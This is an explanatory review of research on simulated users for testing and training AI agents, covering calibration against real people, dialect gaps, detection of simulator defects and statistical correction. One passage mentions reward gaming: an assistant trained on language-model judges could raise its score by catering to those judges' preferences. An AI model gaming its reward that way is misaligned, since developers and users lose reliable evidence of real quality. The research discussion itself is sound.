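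The American participants identified as either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE). The agent succeeded in 50.6% of conversations with the first group and 39.4% with the second. This gap remained statistically significant after Seshadri and colleagues accounted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over (52.1% compared with 33.4%), though only 22 of the AAVE speakers were in that age group. Because the researchers recruited no other groups of Americans, they can't separate the effect of dialect from that of race.

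The simulated customers matched the AAVE group less well, with a calibration error of 20.3 points compared with 11.7 for the other group. The difference in success rates largely explains this, since the researchers compared both groups with the same simulated results. A developer who tested only with the simulator would not have known that the agent was serving one group worse.

Matching people's average style would not have revealed it either. The two groups wrote almost equally long messages (12.6 and 12.4 words on average) and were about equally polite. The clearest difference was in how often the agent took the right action with the wrong details, which happened in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers and 25.2% of those with the other group.

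Differences between countries were smaller. Among people aged 18 to 34, the agent succeeded 46.2% of the time with Indians, 43.7% with Nigerians, 43.5% with Kenyans and 49.2% with American speakers of Standard English. None of these differences was statistically significant. The calibration error was lowest for the Americans, at 13.0 points, and highest for the Indians, at 18.9.

Seshadri and colleagues then gave the simulated customer a typical name and home city from each country. The calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. Adding such details evidently doesn't reliably make a simulator represent a group.

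### Does simulation make every task easier?

The Carnegie Mellon researchers describe simulation as an "easy mode", but Seshadri and colleagues found that it can either underestimate or overestimate an agent's success with real people. They grouped tasks by how often the agent succeeded in five attempts with a simulated customer. The agent succeeded with 30.8% of American participants on tasks where it had failed all five simulated attempts, and with only 39.0% on tasks where it had succeeded in three of the five.

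The result for the hardest tasks is probably due in part to chance. An agent that solves a task 20% of the time will still fail five attempts in a row about a third of the time ($0.8^5\approx0.33$). Some tasks in the "never" group were therefore probably easier than they looked, and the agent would have done better on them on a second try even with the same simulator. A short prompt instruction telling the simulator to use polite phrases sparingly moved 11 of the 18 tasks to a different difficulty level, which suggests that the levels were not very stable.

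The drop from 60% to 39% is harder to explain by chance. The average success rate across all the shop tasks was about 68%, so repeating the attempts was more likely to raise that group's rate than lower it. But each level contained only three tasks, so one unusual task could have a large effect.

The overall averages agree better. Across the 18 tasks, the agent succeeded 50.0% of the time with simulated customers and 45.2% with Americans. Seshadri and colleagues weighted every difficulty level equally. Hard tasks make up a smaller share of the full benchmark, so a simulator that is too easy on ordinary tasks raises the average more there. The studies also used different agents and simulators. The results suggest that a capable role-playing model makes most tasks easier, but its effect on the hardest ones is uncertain.

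A poor simulator can make tasks harder for the agent. When Phan and colleagues had two small, general-purpose Qwen models play the customer, the agent's success rate was about 15 percentage points lower than with human customers.

Even if an agent succeeded equally often with real and simulated customers, it could be failing for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. The user was mainly responsible for 62% of the failures with people, often because of a misunderstanding or because they did only part of what the task required. With simulated customers, the user was mainly responsible for 40% and the agent for 49%. Developers who study only simulated failures may therefore put too much effort into correcting the agent's mistakes and too little into helping confused customers.

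### Newer models

Most of the 31 models in the Carnegie Mellon study are now out of date. Phan and colleagues scored newer ones against the same human data, but without the survey ratings. The table compares some of these with two of the older models, also scored without the ratings. OSim-8B is one of the simulators from *ODYSSIM*. Phan and colleagues trained MIMESIS-9B on real users' messages and on users' accounts of what they were thinking.

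| Customer | Style | Information | Clarification | Error reaction | Outcomes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 87.4 | 97.9 | 88.0 | 93.5 | 91.9 | 91.8 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 32.6 | 71.9 | 46.6 | 44.9 | 86.1 | 56.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.1 | 86.6 | 74.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 76.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 48.1 | 88.5 | 70.4 | 60.5 | 79.2 | 69.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.2 | 89.8 | 74.5 | 82.8 | 81.2 | 76.7 |
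| MIMESIS-9B | 51.8 | 87.6 | 75.8 | 92.5 | 93.1 | 80.2 |
| OSim-8B | 62.1 | 85.9 | 77.1 | 90.5 | 86.5 | 80.4 |

Claude has improved a good deal at simulating users, but GPT-5.5 only matches the much older DeepSeek-V3.1. The two small models trained to simulate users score slightly higher than either, but still more than 11 points below real people.

The outcome scores are less certain than the others. Phan and colleagues used a GPT-5.5 agent, but the 63.6% they report for real people matches the earlier result for a GPT-5.2 agent. If they reused that figure, part of the roughly 20-point gap they found with commercial models comes from the better agent, and MIMESIS may be harder to help than real customers.

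*CUEing User Simulators* also reuses most of the Carnegie Mellon conversations, and shows that a simulated customer can sound more human yet give less realistic results. With an ordinary prompt, Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite produced a success rate 21 points away from the rate with human customers. Adding descriptions written by Persona Policies gave the most human-like messages of the methods compared, according to an automatic classifier. That classifier favours Persona Policies, which used the same behavioural features in its search. But the descriptions also widened the gap in success rate to 34 points.

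Simulator rankings also change with the setting. Zhou and colleagues compared six simulators using 351 real sessions with nine agents. One built on Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest, with 70 out of 100, and MIMESIS-9B scored lowest, with 51.

### People with goals of their own

The participants in both τ-bench studies were playing roles too. Someone paid to return an imaginary water bottle loses nothing if the return fails, and can't decide to keep it. The Carnegie Mellon researchers also had GPT-5 discard conversations in which a participant had played the role badly. In a check of 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers had accepted. This filtering may have removed some of the carelessness and confusion of real customers. τ-bench's faulty tasks make the exact success rates less reliable, but they matter less when comparing people with simulators, because both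 faced the same tasks.

Records of real shopping avoid the problem of assigned goals. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 sessions from 3,526 Amazon customers who had agreed to share their data. At each step, a language model received the current page and all the shopper's earlier actions, and had to predict the next action. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the shopper's action exactly, including the product clicked or the words typed.

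The best model without special training, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. This sounds worse than it is, because nobody could score 100% on such a test when even the same shopper might not repeat a stray click. The models also received only the text of each page, while shoppers saw pictures too, and all the models are now old.

Shoppers searched 2.8 times per session on average, rarely used filters, and bought something in only about 14% of sessions. Models that hadn't been trained on shopping sessions tended to keep their first search, filter the results and buy something. For example, one shopper typed "tee conector" and then corrected the spelling, whereas Claude clicked on a product from the misspelled search. Lu and colleagues suggest that models behave this way because developers test them on whether they complete tasks. After training on other shopping sessions, a small Qwen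 model was right 17.26% of the time, and its searching again and giving up were much closer to what people do.

Whether users give up matters even more when the agent is trying to sell something. Chen (2026), in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away*, studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and real customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment. Chen gave a simulator each real conversation up to a certain point and had it write the customer's next message. Another language model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the customer seemed to buying.

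The simulator was nearly accurate for customers who eventually paid. For those who didn't, 13.5% of simulated messages showed resistance, compared with 25.1% of real ones, and the customer was considering the purchase in 40.1% of simulated messages, compared with 21.9% of real ones. Real customers said they were busy and stopped replying, while simulated ones asked about the price.

Chen also told the simulator that it could be uninterested or impatient. This instruction removed most of the average error, but mainly by making the eventual buyers too reluctant. The simulator still couldn't identify which customers were about to leave.

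## How can one tell whether a simulator is good enough?

Chen's revised simulator showed about the right amount of resistance on average, but from the wrong customers. That might do for a company forecasting its total sales. It would not do for one training an agent to notice when a customer is losing interest. Whether a simulator is good enough depends on its use, and researchers test for three different things:

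- **Does it look human?** Judges see a real and a simulated user and try to pick the real one.
- **Does it behave like the population it represents?** Researchers compare statistics from many conversations, as the User-Sim Index does.
- **Does it lead to the right conclusion about agents?** Researchers check whether the agents that do well with simulated users also do well with real ones.

A simulator can pass one of these tests and fail another.

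### Looking human

*SWE-Together* (Wu, Zhao et al., 2026) turns recordings of programmers working with coding agents into a benchmark of 109 tasks. A language model plays the programmer, using a list of what the original programmer wanted and when they stepped in. After each of the agent's turns, the simulator sends a message or, by default, stays silent.

Four annotators compared pairs of sessions for the same task, one with a real programmer and one with a simulated one, and chose the session they thought was real. They picked the simulated user in 46% of 312 choices; guessing would give about 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 40.5% to 51.6%, so the result is compatible with guessing, but also with annotators who are right almost 60% of the time. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the interval treats the choices as independent even though they cover only 52 tasks.

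Annotators can score near 50% even when simulated and real users differ greatly in statistical terms, because they judge one pair at a time. In an invented example, 30% of simulated users thank the agent and 20% of real ones do. An annotator who labels the user who says thank you as simulated, and guesses when both or neither do, will be right 55% of the time. Across 1,000 conversations of each kind, the same ten-point difference is about five times its standard error. Pairwise judging also can't reveal a lack of variety among the simulated users.

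A simulator can also look human without responding sensibly to the agent. According to *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), when a new agent departed from the recorded session, SWE-Together's simulated programmer had no suitable message and mostly accepted the work or told the agent to continue. *SWE-WhatIf* proposes a rival simulator, so its finding may be biased, but the behaviour fits SWE-Together's design, in which the simulated programmer stays silent by default. Real programmers often type "continue", so an annotator would have little reason to suspect that the message came from a simulator.

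People also miss serious faults. In a November 2026 study of how to evaluate user simulators, Zhou and colleagues showed raters pairs of simulated sessions, one with a deliberate defect. The raters identified the defective session 56% of the time, with "unsure" counted as half right. They did no better than guessing when the simulated user gave away all the requirements at the start, and reached only 68% when the user switched to another language after the first message.

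### Reaching the right conclusion about agents

*SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) tests whether simulated users rate assistants as people do. In 909 conversations, 107 people used nine assistants to work through a maths problem or write a document, and they rated the assistants from 1 to 10. GPT-4o then played the users in the same tasks, and a second copy of GPT-4o rated the assistants.

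Individual ratings are very noisy. In 34 cases, two people worked on the same maths problem with the same assistant. In more than half of these pairs, the ratings differed by more than a point, and in 35% only one person reached the right answer. Dou and colleagues therefore averaged the ratings within 27 groups, one for each combination of assistant and difficulty level (or type of document), and measured how well the rankings of the simulated and human averages agreed.

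With an ordinary prompt, the rank correlation was 0.61 for maths and 0.55 for documents. Giving the simulator a profile of each user raised these to 0.77 and 0.70. When the GPT-4o judge rated the real conversations, its ratings correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. With this judge, a better simulator could therefore improve the maths result only slightly, but could improve the document result more.

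These simulated users still wrote longer messages than real users, averaging 23.5 words in maths and 58.2 in document writing, compared with 15.5 and 32.6. Telling the simulator how long its messages should be cut the document average to 30.5 words but did little to improve its agreement with human ratings. So the simulator most useful for ranking assistants was not the closest to human message length.

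The correlations may somewhat overstate the simulator's accuracy. GPT-4o wrote each profile from the same conversation that the simulator then re-enacted. If someone lost patience with a weak assistant, the profile could record impatience as part of their character, and the simulated conversation would go badly for the same assistant again. The profiles would contain no such clues about a new assistant. The 27 groups also mix assistants with difficulty levels, so some of the correlation could come just from the simulator having more trouble with hard problems.

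Simulated and human conversations can have equal success rates but fail in different ways, so *CUEing User Simulators* checks separately whether the simulated conversations fail where the human ones did, whether the user or the agent was at fault, and what kind of mistake the agent made.

### Breaking simulators on purpose

Zhou and colleagues wanted to know whether tests like these notice when something is wrong. They took real sessions in which people worked with agents on apps, games, designs and other products, and replayed each one with a simulated user. Then they replayed it again with the same opening message and the same agent, but with one of ten defects added to the simulated user. For a given test score $s$, the drop caused by the defect is

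$$d_i=s(\text{sound replay}_i)-s(\text{defective replay}_i).$$

A suite of tests counted as detecting a defect if the average drop in at least one of its scores was reliably above zero. For scores that describe whole populations, Zhou and colleagues compared repeated samples of 100 sessions instead of single replays.

They adapted four existing suites, including one from SimulatorArena, one from SWE-Together, and VISTA, a 2026 toolkit that checks whether a simulated user stays consistent with its profile, knowledge and goal. The table shows which defects these three detected.

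| Defect in the simulated user | SimulatorArena | VISTA | SWE-Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes easy on one particular agent | no | no | no |
| Stays dissatisfied however good the work is | yes | yes | yes |
| Approves broken work | yes | no | no |
| Stops too early | no | no | yes |
| States all requirements at the start | yes | yes | yes |
| Wants a different product | no | yes | no |
| Forgets firm requirements | no | no | yes |
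| Writes in a different style | yes | no | yes |
| Switches language | yes | yes | no |
| Debugs the agent's work for it | yes | yes | yes |
| **Total** | **6** | **5** | **6** |

The fourth suite, the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index, detected none of the ten, but it had only one score to detect them with, while the others had several. The criterion counts any reliable drop as a detection, which favours suites with many scores. For example, SimulatorArena is credited with detecting the approval of broken work because its writing-style score fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale, although writing style has little to do with that fault.

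When Zhou and colleagues combined each suite's scores into one, SimulatorArena, VISTA and SWE-Together almost always ranked a group of simulated users who approved broken work above a group of sound ones. In SimulatorArena, the assistant's rating rose by about one point out of ten because the user kept praising it. In SWE-Together, the user made far fewer corrections.

This is partly because of how Zhou and colleagues adapted the suites. Wu and colleagues count corrections to measure the agent, and Dou and colleagues check whether the assistant ratings match people's, not whether they are high. Zhou and colleagues appear to have treated few corrections and high ratings as signs of a good simulated user. Their result is a sound warning to developers who might select simulated conversations by such scores, but it doesn't show that the original benchmarks favor overly agreeable simulated users.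 This explanation applies less to VISTA, whose consistency scores do measure the simulated user. Those scores may have risen because a simulated user who only approves has few chances to contradict their profile.

### A suite with three levels

Zhou and colleagues propose their own suite, which detected all ten defects. It scores a simulator at three levels:

1. **Ranking agents.** A language model labels each of the user's reactions. Acceptances and decisions to stop count in the agent's favour, and corrections and rejections count against it. The suite ranks the agents by these reactions and compares the order with one from real users.
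2. **Matching the population.** The suite compares what simulated and real users do, how they write, how they react to errors and how much of the information they supply.
3. **Matching the individual.** For each replay, a language model checks whether the simulated user kept the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

The perfect score should be discounted somewhat, because the same people chose the defects and designed the scores. The more detailed results also show that none of the population scores detected simulated users who stopped too early. Simulated users without these defects talked for longer than real users, so cutting their conversations short made them look more human.

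Similarly, when 10% to 50% of the simulated users approved broken work, the score for what users do was usually higher than when none did. The other simulated users probably complained more than people do, so a few who approved broken work brought the average closer to the human one. The score fell reliably only when every user approved broken work. A simulated population can therefore score well because opposite errors offset each other.

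The suite is also much better at detecting a defect across hundreds of replays than at identifying individual defective replays. Its best score for individual replays ranked a sound replay above a defective one from a different session 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

It is also hard to judge a replay against the original session when the user's choices depend on what the agent suggests. In one of the paper's examples, a real user wanted to start a YouTube channel, liked the agent's suggestion of alternate history, and built the channel around it. In the replay, the simulated user chose digital mysteries instead. VISTA and SWE-Together gave this full marks for keeping to the goal, while the new suite rated it a major departure. But the real user had no fixed topic at the start, and someone talking to a different agent might reasonably choose a different one, so it isn't obvious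 that the new suite is right.

Zhou and colleagues used this suite in the comparison of six simulators mentioned above. Three use the team's own profile-based method with different models. The other three are the simulators from SimulatorArena and τ²-bench (the successor to τ-bench), and MIMESIS-9B.

| Simulator | Ranking agents | Population | Individual | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profile-based, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
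| SimulatorArena, GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| Profile-based, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| Profile-based, Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench, GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS-9B | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator is best at all three levels. SimulatorArena's simulator ranks agents best, but the Sonnet 5 simulator matches both the population and the individuals better. The nine agents form 36 pairs, and the reported rank correlations imply that SimulatorArena's simulator put 30 of them in the same order as real users did, compared with 26 for the Sonnet 5 simulator. With so few agents, a difference of four pairs decides which simulator comes first. The same language model also labelled the reactions of real and simulated users, so any bias it has would affect the agent rankings from both groups.

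MIMESIS-9B ranks last, but it received less information than the others, only a goal and the agent's messages. Phan and colleagues also built it mainly for training, and they propose judging simulators partly by the agents trained with them.

### When simulators agree with one another

All of these checks need data from real users. A developer without any can check whether several simulators agree, but agreement can't reveal an error that they share. In *Wrong Together*, Zerhoudi (2026) used six language models to simulate the answers of survey respondents from 12 countries, and found that about 58% of the variance in the models' errors was common to all six.

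Shared errors distort comparisons less than they distort single estimates. If every model overstates support for a policy by 15 points in both Kenya and Japan, the estimated difference between the countries is still correct. About 65% of the shared error was constant across countries. By the same logic, a simulator that overstates every agent's success rate by the same amount would still rank the agents correctly. But only part of the error cancels, and the average error was 19.9 percentage points for a single country's answers and 16.6 for the difference between two countries.

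### Correcting many simulated conversations with a few real ones

Even a simulator that has passed tests against human data can mislead. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes a replication of 156 experiments in which language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects found in people. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people. Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers who want firm conclusions also collect some human data in each new study and use it to correct the simulated results.

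One way to do this is *prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for any setting with many cheap predictions and a few trusted measurements. Researchers have since applied it to simulated study participants and to language models that grade other models' answers, though apparently not yet to simulated users of an agent. It would carry over directly. Write $f(X)$ for the result on task $X$ with a simulated user (1 for success, 0 for failure) and $Y$ for the result with a person. The corrected success rate is

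$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}f(\tilde X_i)\;-\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(X_i)-Y_i\big).$$

The first term is the agent's success rate on $N$ tasks with only simulated users. The second is the simulator's average error on $n$ other tasks, which the agent attempts with both a simulated user and a person.

Suppose an agent succeeds on 84% of 1,000 tasks with simulated users. On another 100 tasks, it succeeds 83% of the time with simulated users and 64% with people. The simulator is 19 points too generous, so the corrected estimate is $0.84-(0.83-0.64)=0.65$. Its 95% confidence interval is

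$$\hat\theta\pm1.96\sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2_{f-Y}}{n}+\frac{\sigma^2_f}{N}},$$

where $\sigma^2_f$ is the variance of the simulated results and $\sigma^2_{f-Y}$ the variance of the simulator's errors. The averages alone don't determine the second variance. It depends on how often the simulated and human results differ on the same task:

- If the agent succeeded with the simulated user on every task where it succeeded with the person, the estimate is 0.65 ± 0.08.
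- If the two results were unrelated, it is 0.65 ± 0.12.
- The 100 human conversations by themselves give 0.64 ± 0.09.

So even in the best case, the 1,000 simulated conversations add only as much precision as about 38 more human ones. If the agent succeeded with the person but failed with the simulated user on as few as four of the 100 tasks, the interval is wider than it would be without the simulator. A refinement called PPI++ avoids this loss in large samples by giving the simulated results less weight when they predict the human ones poorly. *Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) presents GLIDE, a software library that includes PPI++ among its methods for evaluating AI systems.

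The method does not require the simulator to be accurate, and *Revisiting inference after prediction* (2023) confirmed that its intervals are valid in cases where an earlier correction method's are not. But the 100 tasks and people must be a random sample of those the developer cares about. Seshadri and colleagues found that the agent's success rate differed by 11 points between two groups of Americans, so a correction learned from the group it served better would overstate its success with the other by that much. Zerhoudi's results suggest that a correction learned from a different group can still be better than none. Offsets learned from seven countries cut the average error in five others from 19.4 to 12.9 percentage points.

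The developer must also keep the 100 human conversations out of the simulator's training and tuning, or the simulator will make smaller errors on them than it does elsewhere. The developer needs new human conversations for each new version of the agent, because it may bring out different errors in the simulator.

The correction also applies only to the average. In the example, the agent succeeded with the simulated user and failed with the person on at least 19 of the 100 tasks. Subtracting 0.19 corrects the reported success rate, but an agent trained with this simulator would still receive full reward on each of those tasks.

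## Do assistants trained on simulated users serve real people better?

Researchers have to let real people compare the trained assistant with the untrained one to find out whether training with a simulated user helped. Suh and colleagues did this with two assistants trained with different simulated users. People preferred one of them to the untrained assistant. They showed no preference between the other and the untrained assistant, although the other's score with its own simulated user had risen a great deal.

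### Changing only the simulated user

Every assistant in the experiment started as the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and went through the same training algorithm with the same judges. Only the simulated user differed. There were four, all built on one 14-billion-parameter model:

- **A plain role-played user** writes every message itself, playing the error-prone, low-effort user described earlier.
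- **A role-played user with real openings** starts from a message that a real person sent to ChatGPT, taken from the WildChat collection, and writes the rest.
- **A role-played user with personas** also starts from a real message, but its instructions may make it impatient, a careless typist, or prone to side questions that the assistant can't answer.
- **A fine-tuned user simulator** learned from the users' side of about 269,000 WildChat conversations. It too starts from a real message.

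A conversation lasts for at most five user messages, and the reward $R$ is the average helpfulness score from the two language-model judges described earlier. The assistant makes five attempts from each starting point, and the algorithm reinforces each attempt according to

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the five rewards. All five attempts use the same persona. Otherwise an attempt could look bad merely because it had drawn the impatient user. Each assistant went through roughly 100,000 simulated conversations in this way.

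### What 283 people preferred

The participants, recruited on Prolific, wrote a blog post, a piece of creative writing or a personal statement on a topic they chose from a list. In each conversation, they completed at least five turns. At each turn, they saw replies from two unnamed assistants side by side, picked the better one and explained why, and the conversation continued from that reply.

| Comparison | Win rate of the first | 95% interval |
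|---|---|---|
| Trained with plain role-played user vs untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8 |
| Trained with fine-tuned simulator vs plain role-played user | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1 |

A tie counts as half a win, so 50% means no overall preference. A win rate of 58% is a real but modest gain. Without ties, people would still prefer the untrained assistant's reply in 42 of every 100 comparisons. Participants often described the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator as more personal and more aware of the context. It tended to lose when people wanted a reply that was short or in a strict format.

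Two features of the design affect how to interpret these numbers. The plain role-played user invented its own opening messages, while the fine-tuned simulator started from real ones, so the two assistants had practised on different requests as well as with different users. Each conversation also continued from the preferred reply, so both assistants were responding to a history partly written by the other. The study is therefore a better measure of the quality of single replies in context than of how well an assistant can steer a whole conversation.

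### How much comes from the simulator?

An automatic test, WildBench, covers more of the possible comparisons. It contains 1,024 difficult WildChat conversations that Suh and colleagues kept out of training. The assistant writes only the last reply, and three language models not used in training check it against about 11 requirements for that conversation.

The table includes one more assistant, trained without any simulated user. It read part of a real conversation and wrote the next reply, which the usual judges scored. Nobody answered that reply, so the training didn't account for how it would affect the rest of the conversation.

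| What the assistant practised with | Requirements met | Win rate over untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (untrained) | 51.1% | – |
| Plain role-played user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-played user with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-played user with personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned user simulator | 61.5% | 68.4% |
| Recorded conversations, no simulator | 61.0% | 67.9% |

Real opening messages account for 3.0 points of the 7.9-point gap between the plain role-played user and the fine-tuned simulator. Adding personas contributes about one more point, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The assistant trained with personas won 51.0% of its direct comparisons with the one trained on real openings alone. The fine-tuned simulator adds another 3.8 points. The order was the same when the experiment started from an even smaller assistant, with 1.5 billion parameters.

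The last row weakens the case for simulated users the most. Training on recorded conversations did as well as training with the best simulator, and better than training with any role-played one. However, WildBench favours training on recordings, because it tests exactly what that assistant practised, writing one reply to a fixed conversation. In full conversations with five simulated test users, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored higher than the one trained on recordings with every user, by 0.9 to 2.2 points out of 100. But the people in the study never used the assistant trained on recordings, so the study shows that a good simulator beats a poor one but leaves open whether it beats having no simulator.

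The benefit also depended on the task. Compared with the plain role-played user, the fine-tuned simulator raised the share of requirements met by 12.9 points in creative writing, 11.8 in role-playing and 10.2 in editing. In maths and coding the difference was not significant. Suh and colleagues suggest this is because these tasks usually have a correct answer, and finding it depends more on the assistant's ability to solve the problem than on how it handles the user. The human study used only writing tasks, where the simulator matters most, so the 58% may be higher than it would be across everything people use an assistant for.

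Chance in training also affects the results. The intervals in the tables cover variation between people or between test conversations, but each assistant comes from a single training run. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every User Says It All*, trained one agent three times with identical settings and got success rates that spanned 6.1 points. Their task and measure were different, but the spread is a reason to trust the overall pattern, which held for two sizes of assistant, more than any single gap of two or three points.

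The experiment is limited in other ways. Assistants with 3 billion parameters have a lot of room to improve, and today's leading assistants are far more capable. The conversations were short and in English. Language models provided all the rewards, so an assistant could raise its score by catering to those models' preferences.

### Why *CollabLLM* did better with people

An earlier study, *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025), got a better result with role-played users. It used them to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to collaborate, then tested the model with 201 people. Compared with the untrained model, the trained model raised their satisfaction by 17.6% and cut the time they spent by 10.4%.

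This is surprising because Suh and colleagues took the instructions for their plain role-played user, their scoring rubric and the outline of their human study from *CollabLLM*. At least three remaining differences could explain the results.

One difference is the reward. *CollabLLM* simulates how the conversation might continue after a reply and scores the reply on what follows, including the quality of the finished work. It also penalises length. This directly rewards the assistant for asking a useful question early and keeping its replies short, which would save people time. Suh and colleagues gave the whole conversation a single score for helpfulness, with no term for the user's time.

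The studies also differed in their training material. *CollabLLM* included collaborative document writing among its training tasks, and its participants then wrote documents. Suh and colleagues trained on the whole range of WildChat requests but tested only on writing.

The third is how people gave their opinion. In the *CollabLLM* study, each person worked with one assistant from start to finish and then rated the experience and the document. A clarifying question can prove useful in that setting, but it may look like the weaker reply when shown beside a complete draft from another assistant.

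I would put most weight on the reward, but no experiment has varied these factors one at a time.

Like *CollabLLM*, a third study with people found a benefit, this time on customer-service tasks. In the small test of Persona Policies described earlier, training with more varied role-played users raised an agent's success with real people by about 7 percentage points, which *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* reports in relative terms as a 23% improvement. Both agents learned by imitating successful conversations, so the result is about which simulated conversations are worth copying.

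### Does a larger model make a better simulated user?

A developer with more computing power could run the simulated user on a larger model. Suh and colleagues did this for both kinds of simulator and tested the resulting assistants on WildBench.

Assistants trained with fine-tuned simulators of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters met 60.7%, 61.5% and 64.8% of the requirements, with most of the gain coming from the largest simulator. For role-played users with personas, replacing the original model with the newer Qwen3-14B gave 57.5%, and Qwen3-32B gave 59.2%. The assistant trained with Qwen3-32B beat the one trained with Qwen3-14B in 53.3% of comparisons, give or take 2.7, so Suh and colleagues' conclusion that size doesn't help role-played users is slightly too strong. But the smallest fine-tuned simulator did at least as well as the largest role-played one.

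Their explanation is that a larger model playing a user writes more fluently but not more like a user, whereas fine-tuning trains a model to match what people write, which a larger model can do more closely. The larger fine-tuned simulators did predict real users' messages better.

Other results on size are mixed. In UserRL (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a set of practice environments for agents that deal with users, a stronger simulated user such as GPT-4o made training easier, though a cheaper open model also worked. Bao and colleagues trained agents with OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b or gpt-oss-120b as the simulated user. After four passes through the training tasks, each agent did better with the simulator it had practised with, by 3.9 and 8.8 points, but after eight passes the order had reversed. The experiment was exploratory, but it suggests that developers can't expect a ranking of simulated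 users by size to hold throughout training.

In Suh and colleagues' experiment, some measures of a simulator's realism predicted the quality of the resulting assistant better than the simulator's size did. Simulators tended to produce better assistants when their messages resembled real ones in meaning and length, and when they left the conversation at the right time. Matching people's capitalisation or average word length made no visible difference.

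### Practising with one simulator and meeting another

Testing a trained assistant with simulated users it didn't encounter in training is cheaper than running a study with people. Suh and colleagues paired every assistant with every simulator, and with a second fine-tuned simulator trained on later WildChat conversations, mostly with newer assistants. The table gives the average judge score out of 100. The rows differ in difficulty, so scores are comparable only within a row.

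| User in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-play | With real openings | With personas | With fine-tuned simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-played | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| With real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| With personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

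A developer who tested only with the plain role-played user would see almost no difference between the trained assistants. With either fine-tuned simulator, the first and last trained assistants differ by about 10 points. The gap also grows during a conversation. Suh and colleagues compared the assistant trained with real openings with the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator. Both did worse at later turns with the fine-tuned user, but the one trained with real openings declined faster. With a role-played user, the difference between them stayed roughly the same throughout the conversation.

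These tests ranked the assistants in the same order as people did, which makes them a useful filter. They are much less reliable as evidence that an assistant has improved. The assistant trained with the plain role-played user gained about 12 points with both fine-tuned simulators, neither of which was used in its training, but people liked it no better than the untrained model. One likely reason is that the same judges were used in training and in these tests, so an assistant that has learned to produce responses they rate highly will score better with any simulated user.

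### MIMESIS: better agents, but only with simulated users

Phan and colleagues built MIMESIS as a training partner, in the most ambitious attempt so far to make simulated users difficult in the ways that people are. They started from the gap of about 20 points, described earlier, between one agent's success with real users and its success with users simulated by leading commercial models. That agent had not trained with any of these users, so the gap doesn't show whether training with a harder simulated user produces a better agent.

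Most recorded conversations contain what people typed but not why. Phan and colleagues therefore used ThoughtTrace, a collection of 2,155 conversations in which users also reported why they sent each message and what they thought of the replies. MIMESIS learned to write a similar thought before each message, but the agent sees only the message.

They then had GPT-5.6 search the same conversations for difficult behaviour and sorted the results into 13 types. The most common, at about 41% of cases, was judging an answer by a standard the user had never mentioned. Next came adding requirements after the assistant had made progress, and not answering its questions. MIMESIS practised these behaviours in customer-support scenarios, with the reward

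$$r=\frac{2e+1.5p+n+0.5c}{5}.$$

Here $e$ scores whether the behaviour appears, $p$ whether it comes at a suitable moment, $n$ whether it sounds natural, and $c$ whether the user stays consistent with the scenario. A third of the scenarios called for no difficult behaviour. The reward is halved if the simulator announces the behaviour instead of acting it out. The 9-billion-parameter version announced it in 41% of its early attempts.

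Consistency counts for only a tenth of this reward, so a simulated user can be convincingly awkward, contradict the scenario and still score 0.9. In one of the paper's examples, a τ-bench customer named Aarav Anderson is reluctant to share information unless necessary. The real participant asked why the agent needed his name and postcode, then gave them. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5 gave identifying details straight away. The larger MIMESIS model kept refusing to identify itself and eventually asked for a transfer. An agent can't learn much from such a customer, because every attempt fails whatever the agent does.

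To test MIMESIS as a training partner, Phan and colleagues trained agents built on Qwen3-8B in five of UserRL's environments and tested them in those five and three others. One agent practised with GPT-5.5 as the user and another with MIMESIS. Each turn received credit for the rewards that came after it, with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t=r_t+0.8\,r_{t+1}+0.8^2\,r_{t+2}+\cdots$$

Nine other models then played the user. The agent trained with MIMESIS scored higher overall with all nine, by 1.5 to 4.6 points, and the average rose from 26.1 to 29.5.

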